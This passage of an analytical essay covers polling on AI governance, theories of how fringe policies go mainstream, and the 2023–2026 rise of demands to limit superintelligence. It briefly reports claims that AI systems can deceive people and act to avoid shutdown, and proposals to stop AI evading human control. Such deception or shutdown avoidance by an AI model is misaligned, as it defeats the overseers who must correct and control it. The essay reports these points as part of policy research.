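The final words, "to maximise your interests", probably had the opposite effect. Like the purpose clause in the war question, they describe what the AI is for, but people can easily read them as a promise that it will succeed. They also leave out the hardest part of governing, which is settling conflicts between people's interests. One law can't maximise the interests of both a landlord and a tenant, or of both a pensioner and the worker who pays for the pension. Respondents may have imagined a personal representative in parliament, when the algorithm would have to serve every other citizen too. None of the four experiments tested a promise like this, so its effect is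 plausible but unmeasured.

The question about giving an algorithm seats in parliament also didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer. The survey did offer it on other questions, where 11% of Europeans chose it on voting by smartphone, 17% on facial recognition and 20% on a tax on technology companies. An algorithm in parliament was a stranger idea than any of these, so a fair number of people presumably had to pick a side without having a view.

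Suppose that 20% of respondents would have chosen "I don't know" if it had been offered, half of them from each side. Support would fall from 51% to 41% and opposition from 49% to 39%, leaving neither side with a majority. Nobody knows the real numbers, and the undecided might not have split evenly. But much of the support was mild, with 16% of Europeans strongly in favour and 35% somewhat in favour, the answer that someone with no firm opinion could most easily give.

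### People who do not read the question

Question wording doesn't affect the answers of respondents who ignore it. Online panels usually pay for each completed survey, so people earn more per hour by clicking through quickly than by thinking about their answers. In the British experiment, participants earned 90 pence for a survey that typically took six and a half minutes. The researchers disabled the "continue" button for half a minute on each scenario to make sure people engaged with the text.

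The experiments give some idea of how common careless answers are, though the number found depends heavily on how strict the checks are. Lünich and colleagues removed 134 of the 1,339 people who had finished their survey, or 10%, for failing an attention check or answering too fast. Hou and colleagues removed 85 of 900, or 9%, for failing their reading test. The British researchers removed only three of 1,201, but they dropped people only for failing two separate checks.

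Polls of young adults may have more careless respondents. Young people are often difficult to recruit, so people who want the survey reward have a reason to claim to be young. If careless respondents also tend to say yes, these polls would overstate young people's support for AI rule. This is a particular concern for the Heartland poll, in which everyone was under 40 and support was highest among people who gave their age as under 30.

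Suppose that a share *b* of respondents always says yes, whatever the question, and that everyone else answers honestly. The yes-sayers contribute *b* to the result. The others make up 1 − *b* of the sample and support the proposal at the true rate, so

observed = *b* + (1 − *b*) × true.

If *b* were 10%, an observed 41% would mean that true support was about 34%. The same *b* would distort a low figure proportionally more. If true support were 4%, the poll would show about 14%, and nearly three quarters of the apparent supporters would not actually support the proposal. These numbers only illustrate the effect and cannot be used to correct any poll, because nobody has measured *b* for the polls on AI rule.

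Random clicking would matter less here. Two of the five possible answers in the Heartland poll counted as support, so people who clicked at random would be counted as supporting each proposal about 40% of the time and would hardly change a result of 41%.

Question format also matters. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked participants to choose between several ways of making community decisions, 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. That format had no "yes" option to click automatically, unlike the one that produced the 41% figure, so yes-saying could explain part of the gap.

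Automatic yes-saying can't account for all of the measured support for giving AI control of most public policy. For true support of 5% to appear as 41%, about 38% of the Heartland sample would have had to say yes automatically. Those people would also have said yes to AI command of the world's largest militaries, but only 35% of respondents did. Even if all of that 35% had answered automatically, which is very hard to believe, about 9% of the remaining respondents would still have supported AI control of most public policy.

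## The Overton window and the evidence on how fringe ideas spread

Even a perfectly worded poll would not show which proposals a politician can safely support. Governments ignore some ideas that 40% of voters like and adopt others that most voters have never heard of. Commentators often use the Overton window to account for this gap between public opinion and policy. The concept began as a way to explain a think tank's purpose to donors.

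### What Overton proposed

Joseph Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. His colleague Joseph Lehman recalled in On the Media's radio programme *How Fringe Ideas Become Policy* that donors understood why they might give to a politician they liked, but a think tank has no vote in the legislature, so Overton had to explain how it could still affect the law.

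In the mid-1990s, Overton worked out the idea on a yellow legal pad and called it the "window of political possibilities". Michigan Capitol Confidential describes Lehman demonstrating it with a piece of plastic that slides over the numbers 0 to 100. If it shows only 30 to 60, politicians will consider only those options, so someone who wants a 20% tax rate has to move the window first.

Overton died in a plane crash in 2003. Lehman and other colleagues then named the idea after him, and Lehman presented it to hundreds of people, mostly from other think tanks. Russell (2006), a former intern at the center, wrote the first published account of the idea for a general audience.

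In that account, the policies on any issue form a line from one extreme to the other. Politicians choose from only part of the line, because voters punish those who stray too far outside that part. It moves when the public's ideas change, so a think tank should try to change those ideas instead of pressing lawmakers for a particular policy. Overton ordered policies by how large a role they gave government and drew the line vertically so that nobody would confuse it with the left-right spectrum.

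His usual example was schooling in Michigan. According to Russell, a politician there in the 1980s could propose small changes to home-schooling rules but could not seriously consider charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. By 2006 charter schools were well established and restricting home schooling had become risky, so the window had moved at both ends.

This history shows that the range of politically safe policies changed, but not that a think tank caused the change. Laura Marsh of the New Republic told On the Media that crediting Overton alone would be "kind of absurd", since Michigan had other influential advocates of school choice, such as Betsy DeVos.

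Lehman (2009) wrote that society usually changes first, then politics, then policy. He called politicians who move the window themselves "a rare and special case". The Mackinac Center still describes politicians as followers more than leaders and advises people with unpopular ideas to win over the public first. It accepts that false beliefs can move the window as well as true ones, and cites the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which contributed to support for the war.

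### What other people added

Two popular parts of the theory did not come from Overton. One is a ladder, proposed by the commentator Joshua Treviño in 2006, on which an idea rises from "unthinkable" through "radical", "acceptable", "sensible" and "popular" to "policy". The ladder helps describe where an idea stands, but it wrongly suggests that ideas naturally move up. Most radical ideas stay radical, and some policies fall back down. For example, the United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its Constitution and repealed it 14 years later.

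The other addition is the tactic of demanding something extreme so that a lesser demand looks moderate. The activist Sean McElwee explained it to On the Media using the example of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. He imagined some Democrats proposing to abolish ICE and pay reparations to detainees, so that a bill to rein in the agency would look like a compromise. If abolition became mainstream, he would ask for something more radical. Lehman told the same programme that the window is "not a negotiating technique".

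Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window* calls the tactic of making extreme demands so that smaller ones seem moderate a "mutant" strain of Overton's theory. Overton wanted advocates to persuade people that an unpopular idea was good, as campaigners for same-sex marriage did from the early 1990s. The tactic, if it works, doesn't require persuading anyone to accept the extreme demand. The article argues that it often backfires, and that calls to abolish the police made Democratic leaders avoid police reform altogether. But it also concedes that Bernie Sanders's campaign for a single public health insurer made Joe Biden's smaller plan seem moderate. Because there are examples on both sides, experiments are a better guide to whether the tactic works.

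### Does an extreme demand make a moderate one look mild?

Six survey experiments from 2017 tested whether an extreme policy changes how people see a moderate one. Respondents judged how liberal or conservative various policies were and said which they preferred. Some also saw an extreme liberal or extreme conservative option. The extreme option made the moderate policy on the same side look more central, and support for it rose.

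Suppose a voter places herself at 50 on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative). She sees one plan at 30 and a rival plan at 68, so she prefers the rival, which is 18 points from her while the first is 20. Then someone proposes a plan at 5, which makes the first plan look more like 35 to her. That plan is now only 15 points away, so she switches to it.

Her own position does not change in this example, and the experiments also found no sign that extreme options changed what people wanted on the issue. The tactic can therefore increase support for a compromise without persuading anyone to support the extreme demand. However, respondents saw the options in a simple list, and no opponent told them that the moderate plan was a first step towards the extreme one.

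Voters judge a political movement by the people making its demands as well as by the demands themselves. A radical flank effect is a change in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more extreme members. The effect may be positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, if the public blames them for the extremists' behaviour.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group with either a moderate agenda (better conditions on factory farms) or a radical one (an end to all use of animals). The group used either peaceful marches or radical tactics, such as blocking traffic and throwing blood and entrails on delivery trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a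 second, moderate group. The table shows how average support changed, in points, on a scale where individual answers typically varied by about 1.7 points.

| Change in the first group | Support for that group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Radical tactics instead of moderate ones | −0.95 | +0.24 |
| Radical agenda instead of a moderate one | −1.93 | no clear difference |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates but reduced support for the radicals by about four times as much. A second experiment, on climate activism, gave a similar result. Support for the moderates was 73.2 when the other group damaged property and threw stones, compared with 69.3 when it marched peacefully. In both experiments the moderates' gain was small, about 0.14 standard deviations.

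The agenda result raises doubts about McElwee's tactic of making extreme demands. In both experiments, a radical agenda greatly reduced support for the radical group without clearly raising support for the moderates. This seems to contradict the 2017 experiments, but participants in those compared policies on a single scale. In the climate experiment, the radical group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, while the moderates offered public education and better local planning rather than a later deadline. An extreme demand may help only a milder version of the same demand.

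Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive effect, because participants read about both groups within minutes. In real politics, opponents can also spend months telling voters that the two groups are the same. An experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults suggests that moderates should answer this claim openly. The presence of radicals raised support for a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from what the radicals had done.

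Research on real protests is less clear. Social Change Lab, a research group, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The surveys also found some signs of polarisation. They had no comparison group that had missed the protests, so something else could have caused the change in support.

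*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* analyzed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. When coverage of the radical group Last Generation increased, support for the more moderate Fridays for Future rose briefly in news articles and in comments on left-leaning outlets, but fell in comments on right-leaning ones. Neither pattern appeared over longer periods. A contrast effect that lasts for days might help a bill nearing a vote, but it would do little to shift the limits of debate permanently.

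Protesters can also draw attention to an issue while making themselves disliked. In an experiment described in Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), extreme protests made participants more concerned about climate change and more willing to act than moderate protests did, even though they supported the extreme group less.

### Learning what other people think

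Everything so far assumes that people say what they believe, but people sometimes publicly state views they don't hold because they fear the social consequences of being honest. The economist Timur Kuran studied this behavior, which is called preference falsification. He argued that many people in the late Soviet Union opposed the communist regime but kept quiet because they thought others supported it. Their silence then helped convince everyone else that the support was real.

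People in democracies can also misjudge each other's views. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) cites a finding that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation. When people make this kind of mistake, public information about what others think could change what they are willing to say, even if it doesn't change their own views.

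Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. Hillary Clinton won Pittsburgh's county in the 2016 presidential election, but Donald Trump won the larger metropolitan area. So the researchers could truthfully tell a random half of the participants that Clinton had won locally and the other half that Trump had. They then offered each participant a small payment to let the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation.

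Half of each group knew their decision would stay anonymous. The rest read that individual decisions would go on a website that other local participants could visit, with hints that names might appear too. The table gives the share who allowed the donation.

| What participants heard | Private decision | Public decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won locally | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won locally | 31% | 33% |

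Among people who heard that Clinton had won, a third fewer donated to the organisation when their donation would be public, but there was no such drop among those who heard that Trump had won. The gap between private and public donation rates differed by 12 percentage points between the two groups, with a margin of error of about 9, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Private donations were almost the same in both groups, which suggests that news of Trump's win made people who were already hostile to immigration more willing to show it, rather than making people more hostile.

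A second experiment tested how other people judge the donors. About 1,800 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had donated to the same organisation. They gave significantly more to people who had donated publicly in an area they believed Trump had won. Bursztyn and colleagues think the Democrats saw these donors as possibly just going along with their neighbours. A view that seems popular is therefore easier to express, because speakers expect less disapproval and critics do punish them less.

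These results complicate Overton's advice to persuade the public first. A window can move quickly without persuasion if an election, referendum or poll reveals support that people had been hiding. Inflated headlines about AI and government could therefore shift what people are willing to say, since a reader who privately likes the idea of AI lawmakers might speak up after reading that half of Europeans agree. Nobody has tested this for AI, and an election result is a much more believable signal than one online poll.

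### Why sudden shifts are hard to predict

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a crowd's behavior can depend on a few people. He gave each member of the crowd a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. His example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies to voicing an unpopular opinion.

In a group of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak up before that person will. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, and the person with threshold 1 then joins in. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

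If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two others to speak. Only one person speaks instead of 100, although the crowd's average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter observed that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them.

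The example is fragile by design, since each link in the chain is a single person. But Granovetter found similar jumps in less contrived crowds. Let *F*(*x*) be the number of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If *r* people have spoken so far, the number at the next step is

*r*(next) = *F*(*r*),

and the process stops when *r* = *F*(*r*). Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the process stops at about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone joins. The average person is equally cautious in both crowds, but the second has slightly more people at the bold end.

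An ordinary poll could not tell these crowds apart, because it would measure people's opinions, while the outcome depends on how many others must act before each person joins in. People may not know that number themselves. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

Real people also care who has spoken, which the simple model leaves out. A cautious legislator may ignore 50 activists and then follow one respected colleague. People also tend to hear from their own friends and party first, so a view can spread through one group without reaching others. Both facts make prediction even harder. The model is a good reason to distrust anyone who is sure whether a fringe proposal will stay on the fringe or soon spread.

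### A problem, a proposal and a political moment

An idea that people are willing to discuss may still not reach a government's agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon studied how ideas get there in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He drew on 23 case studies and on 247 interviews about health and transport policy, conducted between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the US federal government.

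Kingdon concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a worrying statistic. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone asks for them. Politics changes through elections, new officials and shifts in the national mood. An idea has its best chance when all three come together, usually because someone who has been waiting for the moment connects them. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

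Health maintenance organisations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee paid in advance, are one of his examples. Such plans had existed in the United States for decades. In 1970 the Nixon administration needed a response to rising medical costs, and a doctor named Paul Ellwood was ready with these plans and a new name for them. Congress passed a law to support them in 1973, although the public had not been demanding them.

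Kingdon called these brief opportunities "policy windows", a term easily confused with the Overton window, which is a range of acceptable policies rather than a period of time. A policy window can close before anyone uses it. A proposal can stay within the Overton window for years and make no progress because no problem makes it urgent.

His evidence comes from one country and mostly from insiders, who may overrate insiders' influence. Interviews also can't show what would have happened if Ellwood had stayed home. Still, Kingdon explains why governments act on one acceptable idea and not on many others, which Overton's account does not. He also gives advocates of a currently hopeless idea a reason to draft it in detail, because lawmakers in a hurry after a serious AI accident, for instance, would probably use a bill that had already been written.

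### Objections to the window

Nobody can see the edges of an Overton window, so two commentators can disagree about whether a policy is inside it without either being able to prove the point. But the idea can be made precise. *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), a simulation study, gives attitudes a position *a* on a line centred on 0 and a window of width *w*. A person who expresses an attitude pays

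a penalty of *c* if |*a*| > *w*/2, and nothing otherwise.

In another version, the edges are the most extreme attitudes a person remembers others expressing, so one outspoken person can widen the window for everyone listening. These are assumptions of a simulation, not findings about voters, but they show that researchers should measure the penalty.

American candidates may lose few votes by taking positions away from the centre. Strength In Numbers (2026), a polling newsletter, reports a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which candidates who moved to the "elite middle" on issues gained only one to two percentage points of vote margin. Every voter in the experiment knew the candidates' positions, so the newsletter estimates that the effect in a real campaign would be about half that or less. The study is weaker evidence about proposals beyond the edge of ordinary debate, such as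 putting an AI system in charge of the army, which could lose a candidate far more votes.

A more serious complaint is that the theory can explain any outcome. If a politician backs a strange policy and loses, supporters of the theory can say the policy was outside the window. If she wins, they can say that the window had already moved or that she is one of Lehman's rare leaders who can move it alone. The theory would be testable if they wrote down beforehand where the window's edges are and what would show that they had moved. Even then, threshold models give a reason to expect many failed predictions, so the window is more useful for tracking change than for forecasting it.

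Critics also object that opinion does not lie along one line. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans to describe their ideal party, Strength In Numbers reports. Most self-described moderates belonged to left-wing, right-wing, anti-system or cost-of-living camps rather than a centrist one. *Extremism at the center* (2025) similarly warns that people who choose the midpoint of a left–right scale may include populists as well as moderates.

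Overton has a fair defence here, because he ordered the policies on one issue, not voters' whole outlooks. Policies on AI in government can reasonably be ordered this way, from using AI for assistance to handing decisions over to it. Limits on building superintelligence need a separate scale, because someone could want a strict ban on superintelligence and also want today's AI to decide planning applications. That person would not fit anywhere on a single scale from "against AI" to "for AI".

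The hardest cases for the theory are those in which politicians ignore the public without serious political consequences. Britain's Parliament suspended the death penalty for murder in 1965, when most voters wanted to keep it, and made the change permanent four years later. For decades afterward, polls found majorities for bringing it back, but there was no realistic prospect of Parliament doing so.

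The best reply is that the window depends on what voters will punish, not on what they prefer. Most supporters of the death penalty evidently did not choose their MP on that basis. This saves the theory but weakens the link between polls and politics. A government might adopt an AI system that 60% of people dislike with little electoral risk if few of them would change their vote over it, and a proposal with 40% support could still lose a candidate the election if its opponents cared enough. The reply also leaves out judges, officials and company executives, who make many decisions without facing voters. Kingdon's account is a better guide to their decisions than Overton's.

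### Signs that a window has moved

The best evidence that the Overton window has moved is what politicians do and what happens to them afterwards. The table separates signs that are easy to produce from those that are harder to fake.

| What to look for | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who says it | Activists, commentators, politicians who are about to retire | Party leaders and candidates in close races, from more than one party |
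| What it costs them | Praise from people who already agreed | Opponents attack them for it, and they keep their seats and their position |
| How opponents respond | Ridicule or silence | Detailed counterarguments, or a milder proposal of their own |
| Whether bills follow | One member introduces a bill that never gets a hearing | Committees debate it, members vote on it, and it becomes law |
| Whether budgets follow | A pledge or a strategy paper | Money and staff that survive a change of government |

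How much support a politician loses by endorsing an idea matters most, because it distinguishes politicians who have judged the idea safe from those who simply want attention. But this takes time to observe. A senator who endorses a ban on superintelligence two years before her next election does not yet know whether it will lose her votes.

Media coverage alone is weak evidence that an idea is gaining ground, because journalists also cover ideas for being outrageous. A change in how they cover the idea is better evidence. When reporters stop treating a proposal as a curiosity and start asking both supporters and opponents about its details, they are treating it as a normal political dispute.

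Evidence of a shift can also come from the other end of the range, where positions become harder to defend. In Michigan, the change in what politicians could say against home schooling was as informative as the change in what they could say for charter schools. If limits on superintelligence were becoming mainstream, politicians should find it harder to argue for no limits at all.

A bill or budget can also include a policy before it enters the Overton window. If a ministry has bought an AI system to decide benefit claims but never announced the purchase, no politician has yet had to defend the system to voters.

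## How limits on superintelligence became a mainstream demand

In March 2023, thousands of people asked AI companies to pause their largest training projects for six months, and none of the leading companies did. By December 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules on how fast AI may advance, and Congress had received a bill to ban superintelligence. Most of the polling fits the explanation that politicians and companies caught up with a public that already wanted limits, rather than that the public changed its mind in those years.

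### Opinion from 2018 to 2023

In 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 US adults for what is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person, which is well short of superintelligence. Opinion was almost evenly divided, with 31% supporting the development of such machines, 27% opposing it and the rest taking no side. But 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management.

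Opposition looked much stronger in 2023. In a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, 63% of Americans wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Support for banning AI smarter than humans was also 63% in that year's AIMS survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies moral concern for AI and animals.

Some of the change since 2018 must come from differences in the questions, because a machine smarter than everyone is more alarming than one that beats a typical worker. But some of it was probably a real shift in opinion, since opposition to building sentient AI grew in the AIMS surveys from 2021 to 2023.

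### Two thirds against building it yet

The Future of Life Institute obtained almost the same figure in a poll it released in autumn 2025 alongside its call for a prohibition. Of the 2,000 US adults surveyed, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, at least until it is proven safe. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, defines superhuman AI as systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, so this is one of the few polls specifically about superintelligence.

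The 64% combines the 30% of respondents who said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with the roughly 34% who would allow it once it was proven safe and controllable. Another 16% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) counts only the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" as supporters of the status quo, although ordinary commercial development is arguably closer to it and had about twice as many supporters.

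Respondents read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. They also rated lists of benefits and risks, and 65% considered the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Although the lists included benefits, people who have just considered human extinction may be more cautious than people who have not.

The institute emphasises that people who knew more about AI wanted stricter limits. Of those who scored high on a knowledge test, 72% said superhuman AI should not be built yet, compared with 49% of those who scored low. However, the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People worried about those abilities would therefore tend to score higher, so part of the gap comes from the test's design. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were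 overrepresented among those who wanted development to continue.

### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Safety is easy to favour when it requires no trade-off. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people to weigh it against innovation. In December 2025 they ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents chose between packages whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

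Each package proposed how to regulate AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. It put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and set rules either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose safety-first packages 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. Their preferences for government over company authority and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

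The 12 points may understate the preference for safety. If the features varied independently, both proposals had the same aim in half of the pairs, and safety could not affect those choices. Let *p* be the share of the other pairs in which the safety-first proposal won. The gap is then

½ × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) = *p* − ½,

so a gap of 12 points means that *p* is 62%. That is a clear preference, though many people evidently valued innovation enough to choose it.

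People who saw AI as riskier or less predictable cared more about safety, while left-right ideology made no difference. In China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This is a problem for limiting superintelligence by treaty, since both countries would have to sign it.

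Fox News found a similar split in May 2026 among 1,002 registered US voters, with 51% wanting the country to coordinate its AI rules with others and 49% wanting it to act independently. Neither survey included a question about superintelligence, and people might be more supportive of a treaty if they believed the alternative was losing control of a superintelligent AI.

### A ban beats no regulation and loses to rules

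The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey shows most clearly how support for a ban depends on the alternative. It surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June and gave less weight to those who failed attention checks. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 82% agreed that companies should have to prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it, while 8% disagreed. 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% agreed that losing control was a serious risk that Congress should address.

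These were agree-or-disagree questions, and some people agree with almost any statement, so the forced choices are more informative. The table shows the percentage who chose each option, in the order the options are named.

| Choice | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| Ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
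| Ban or mandatory standards | 21–66 | 26–64 | 18–69 | 19–66 |

Support for the ban fell by 42 points when mandatory standards replaced no regulation as the alternative, so at least 42% of respondents chose the ban in one question but not the other. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition, and the numbers support this.

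The ban itself was almost the same in both questions. It would be illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems, until research had proved the new systems safe. Only a few words at the end differed, with "these systems" in one question and "these more powerful models" in the other. That difference is very unlikely to have affected people's answers.

The ban was also listed second when it won and first when it lost. The more popular option came second in all ten of the survey's choices between two policy approaches, so if AIPI showed the options in the published order, people who tend to pick the last answer would have inflated all ten winning margins. But when AIPI asked people to choose between two goals for AI policy, the first option won 71% to 17%. Order might therefore explain a few points of the 42-point drop, but not most of it.

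The proposed ban lost to mandatory standards, but that doesn't show that voters would let companies build a superintelligence. The ban covered any AI more powerful than what existed in June 2026, including a slightly better chatbot. The standards would require companies to prevent AI from "evading human control", so a voter who feared superintelligence could reasonably choose them because they promised to deal with that danger while allowing other progress. At least 48% of respondents preferred the standards to the ban and also opposed building smarter-than-human AI without proof of control.

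AIPI writes that it included the counterargument to regulation in its central questions, but none of the three choices in the table includes a drawback of mandatory standards, such as delay or an advantage for China. Where AIPI did state opponents' objections elsewhere in the survey, support ranged from 55% for shared international standards to 71% for mandatory safety tests. These majorities are smaller than the 78% who preferred standards to no regulation.

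The results for data centres were less lopsided. Respondents preferred banning new data centres in their community to allowing them without AI rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was allowing them with guardrails, 38% still supported a ban. People may be more determined to stop a building near their home than an AI model.

### Worry in the autumn of 2026

The best recent poll, reported in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), had a random sample and a sponsor with no obvious stake. Of the 2,140 US adults surveyed between 24 and 28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In the 2023 AIMS survey, about half said the pace was too fast. Concern has probably grown since then, although the AIMS researchers also let people say they were not sure, which lowers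 the percentages for the other answers.

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that, in a poll published the same month, Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. AIPI's respondents made much the same distinction.

Young people were less worried about AI than older people in AIPI's opt-in panel, but more worried in the polls that used random samples. AIPI found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 or over. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 or over in AP-NORC's poll thought AI was moving too fast. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of people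 under 30 and 53% of those aged 40 or over considered AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The questions differed, and opinion may have shifted over the summer. Young members of opt-in panels may also be unusually fond of AI or unusually careless in their answers, which adds to the doubts about the Rasmussen poll of voters under 40.

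### From open letters to company proposals

The Future of Life Institute organised an open letter in March 2023. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called for a pause of at least six months on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. They faced few consequences for signing beyond some ridicule, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and many leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", though it did not commit the companies to any action. Within six months, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety and President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025,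 so the warnings and the response to them had not secured lasting limits.

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* went much further than the 2023 statement, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Biden. Agreement between political opponents is better evidence of a shift than many more signatures from researchers would be. But Altman and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, which required nothing of them, did not sign this one.

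In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee who publicly questions her industry's pace may be risking her job, so she has more to lose by signing than a celebrity does. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI's report *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes the essay's three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised to take the first step alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

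According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and cited Meta's delay of a model as an example of what a company could do by itself.

Some companies went beyond endorsing a slowdown and delayed their own work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, which it said had put it at a competitive disadvantage. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Pointer reports. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The same article cites a TechCrunch report linking OpenAI's pause to a series of security incidents, so OpenAI may have paused partly to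 fix security problems rather than on principle. Anthropic said its own delay was unrelated to any incident.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed laws on the pace of AI development, and a few hours later Altman and Brockman published their proposal for limits on superintelligence. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) explains that companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each limit. The limits could rise as safeguards improved.

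OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below the limit while its model became much more capable. InfoCom reports that outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published for its own models. Altman and Brockman say society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass people, but they don't specify what part governments would play.

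### The accord and the bill

Trump met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI at the White House on 29 September. They signed an accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty. The Associated Press described the companies in its headline as agreeing to "self-police". In AIPI's June survey, voters had preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%.

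Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had taken the opposite approach a week earlier. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has three main parts, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out:

- a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can act to destroy or disempower humanity
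- a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to set safety rules
- a pause on developing any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, until the department has its staff and rules in place

People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the bill calls for international agreements to stop anyone from developing superintelligence abroad.

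The pause would affect far more AI than the permanent ban. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so companies would have to stop improving most leading models, not only those close to superintelligence. The ban would be hard to apply. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities amounted to superintelligence. A definition based on "most fields" could also cover a system that excels at research and law but fails at everyday judgment.

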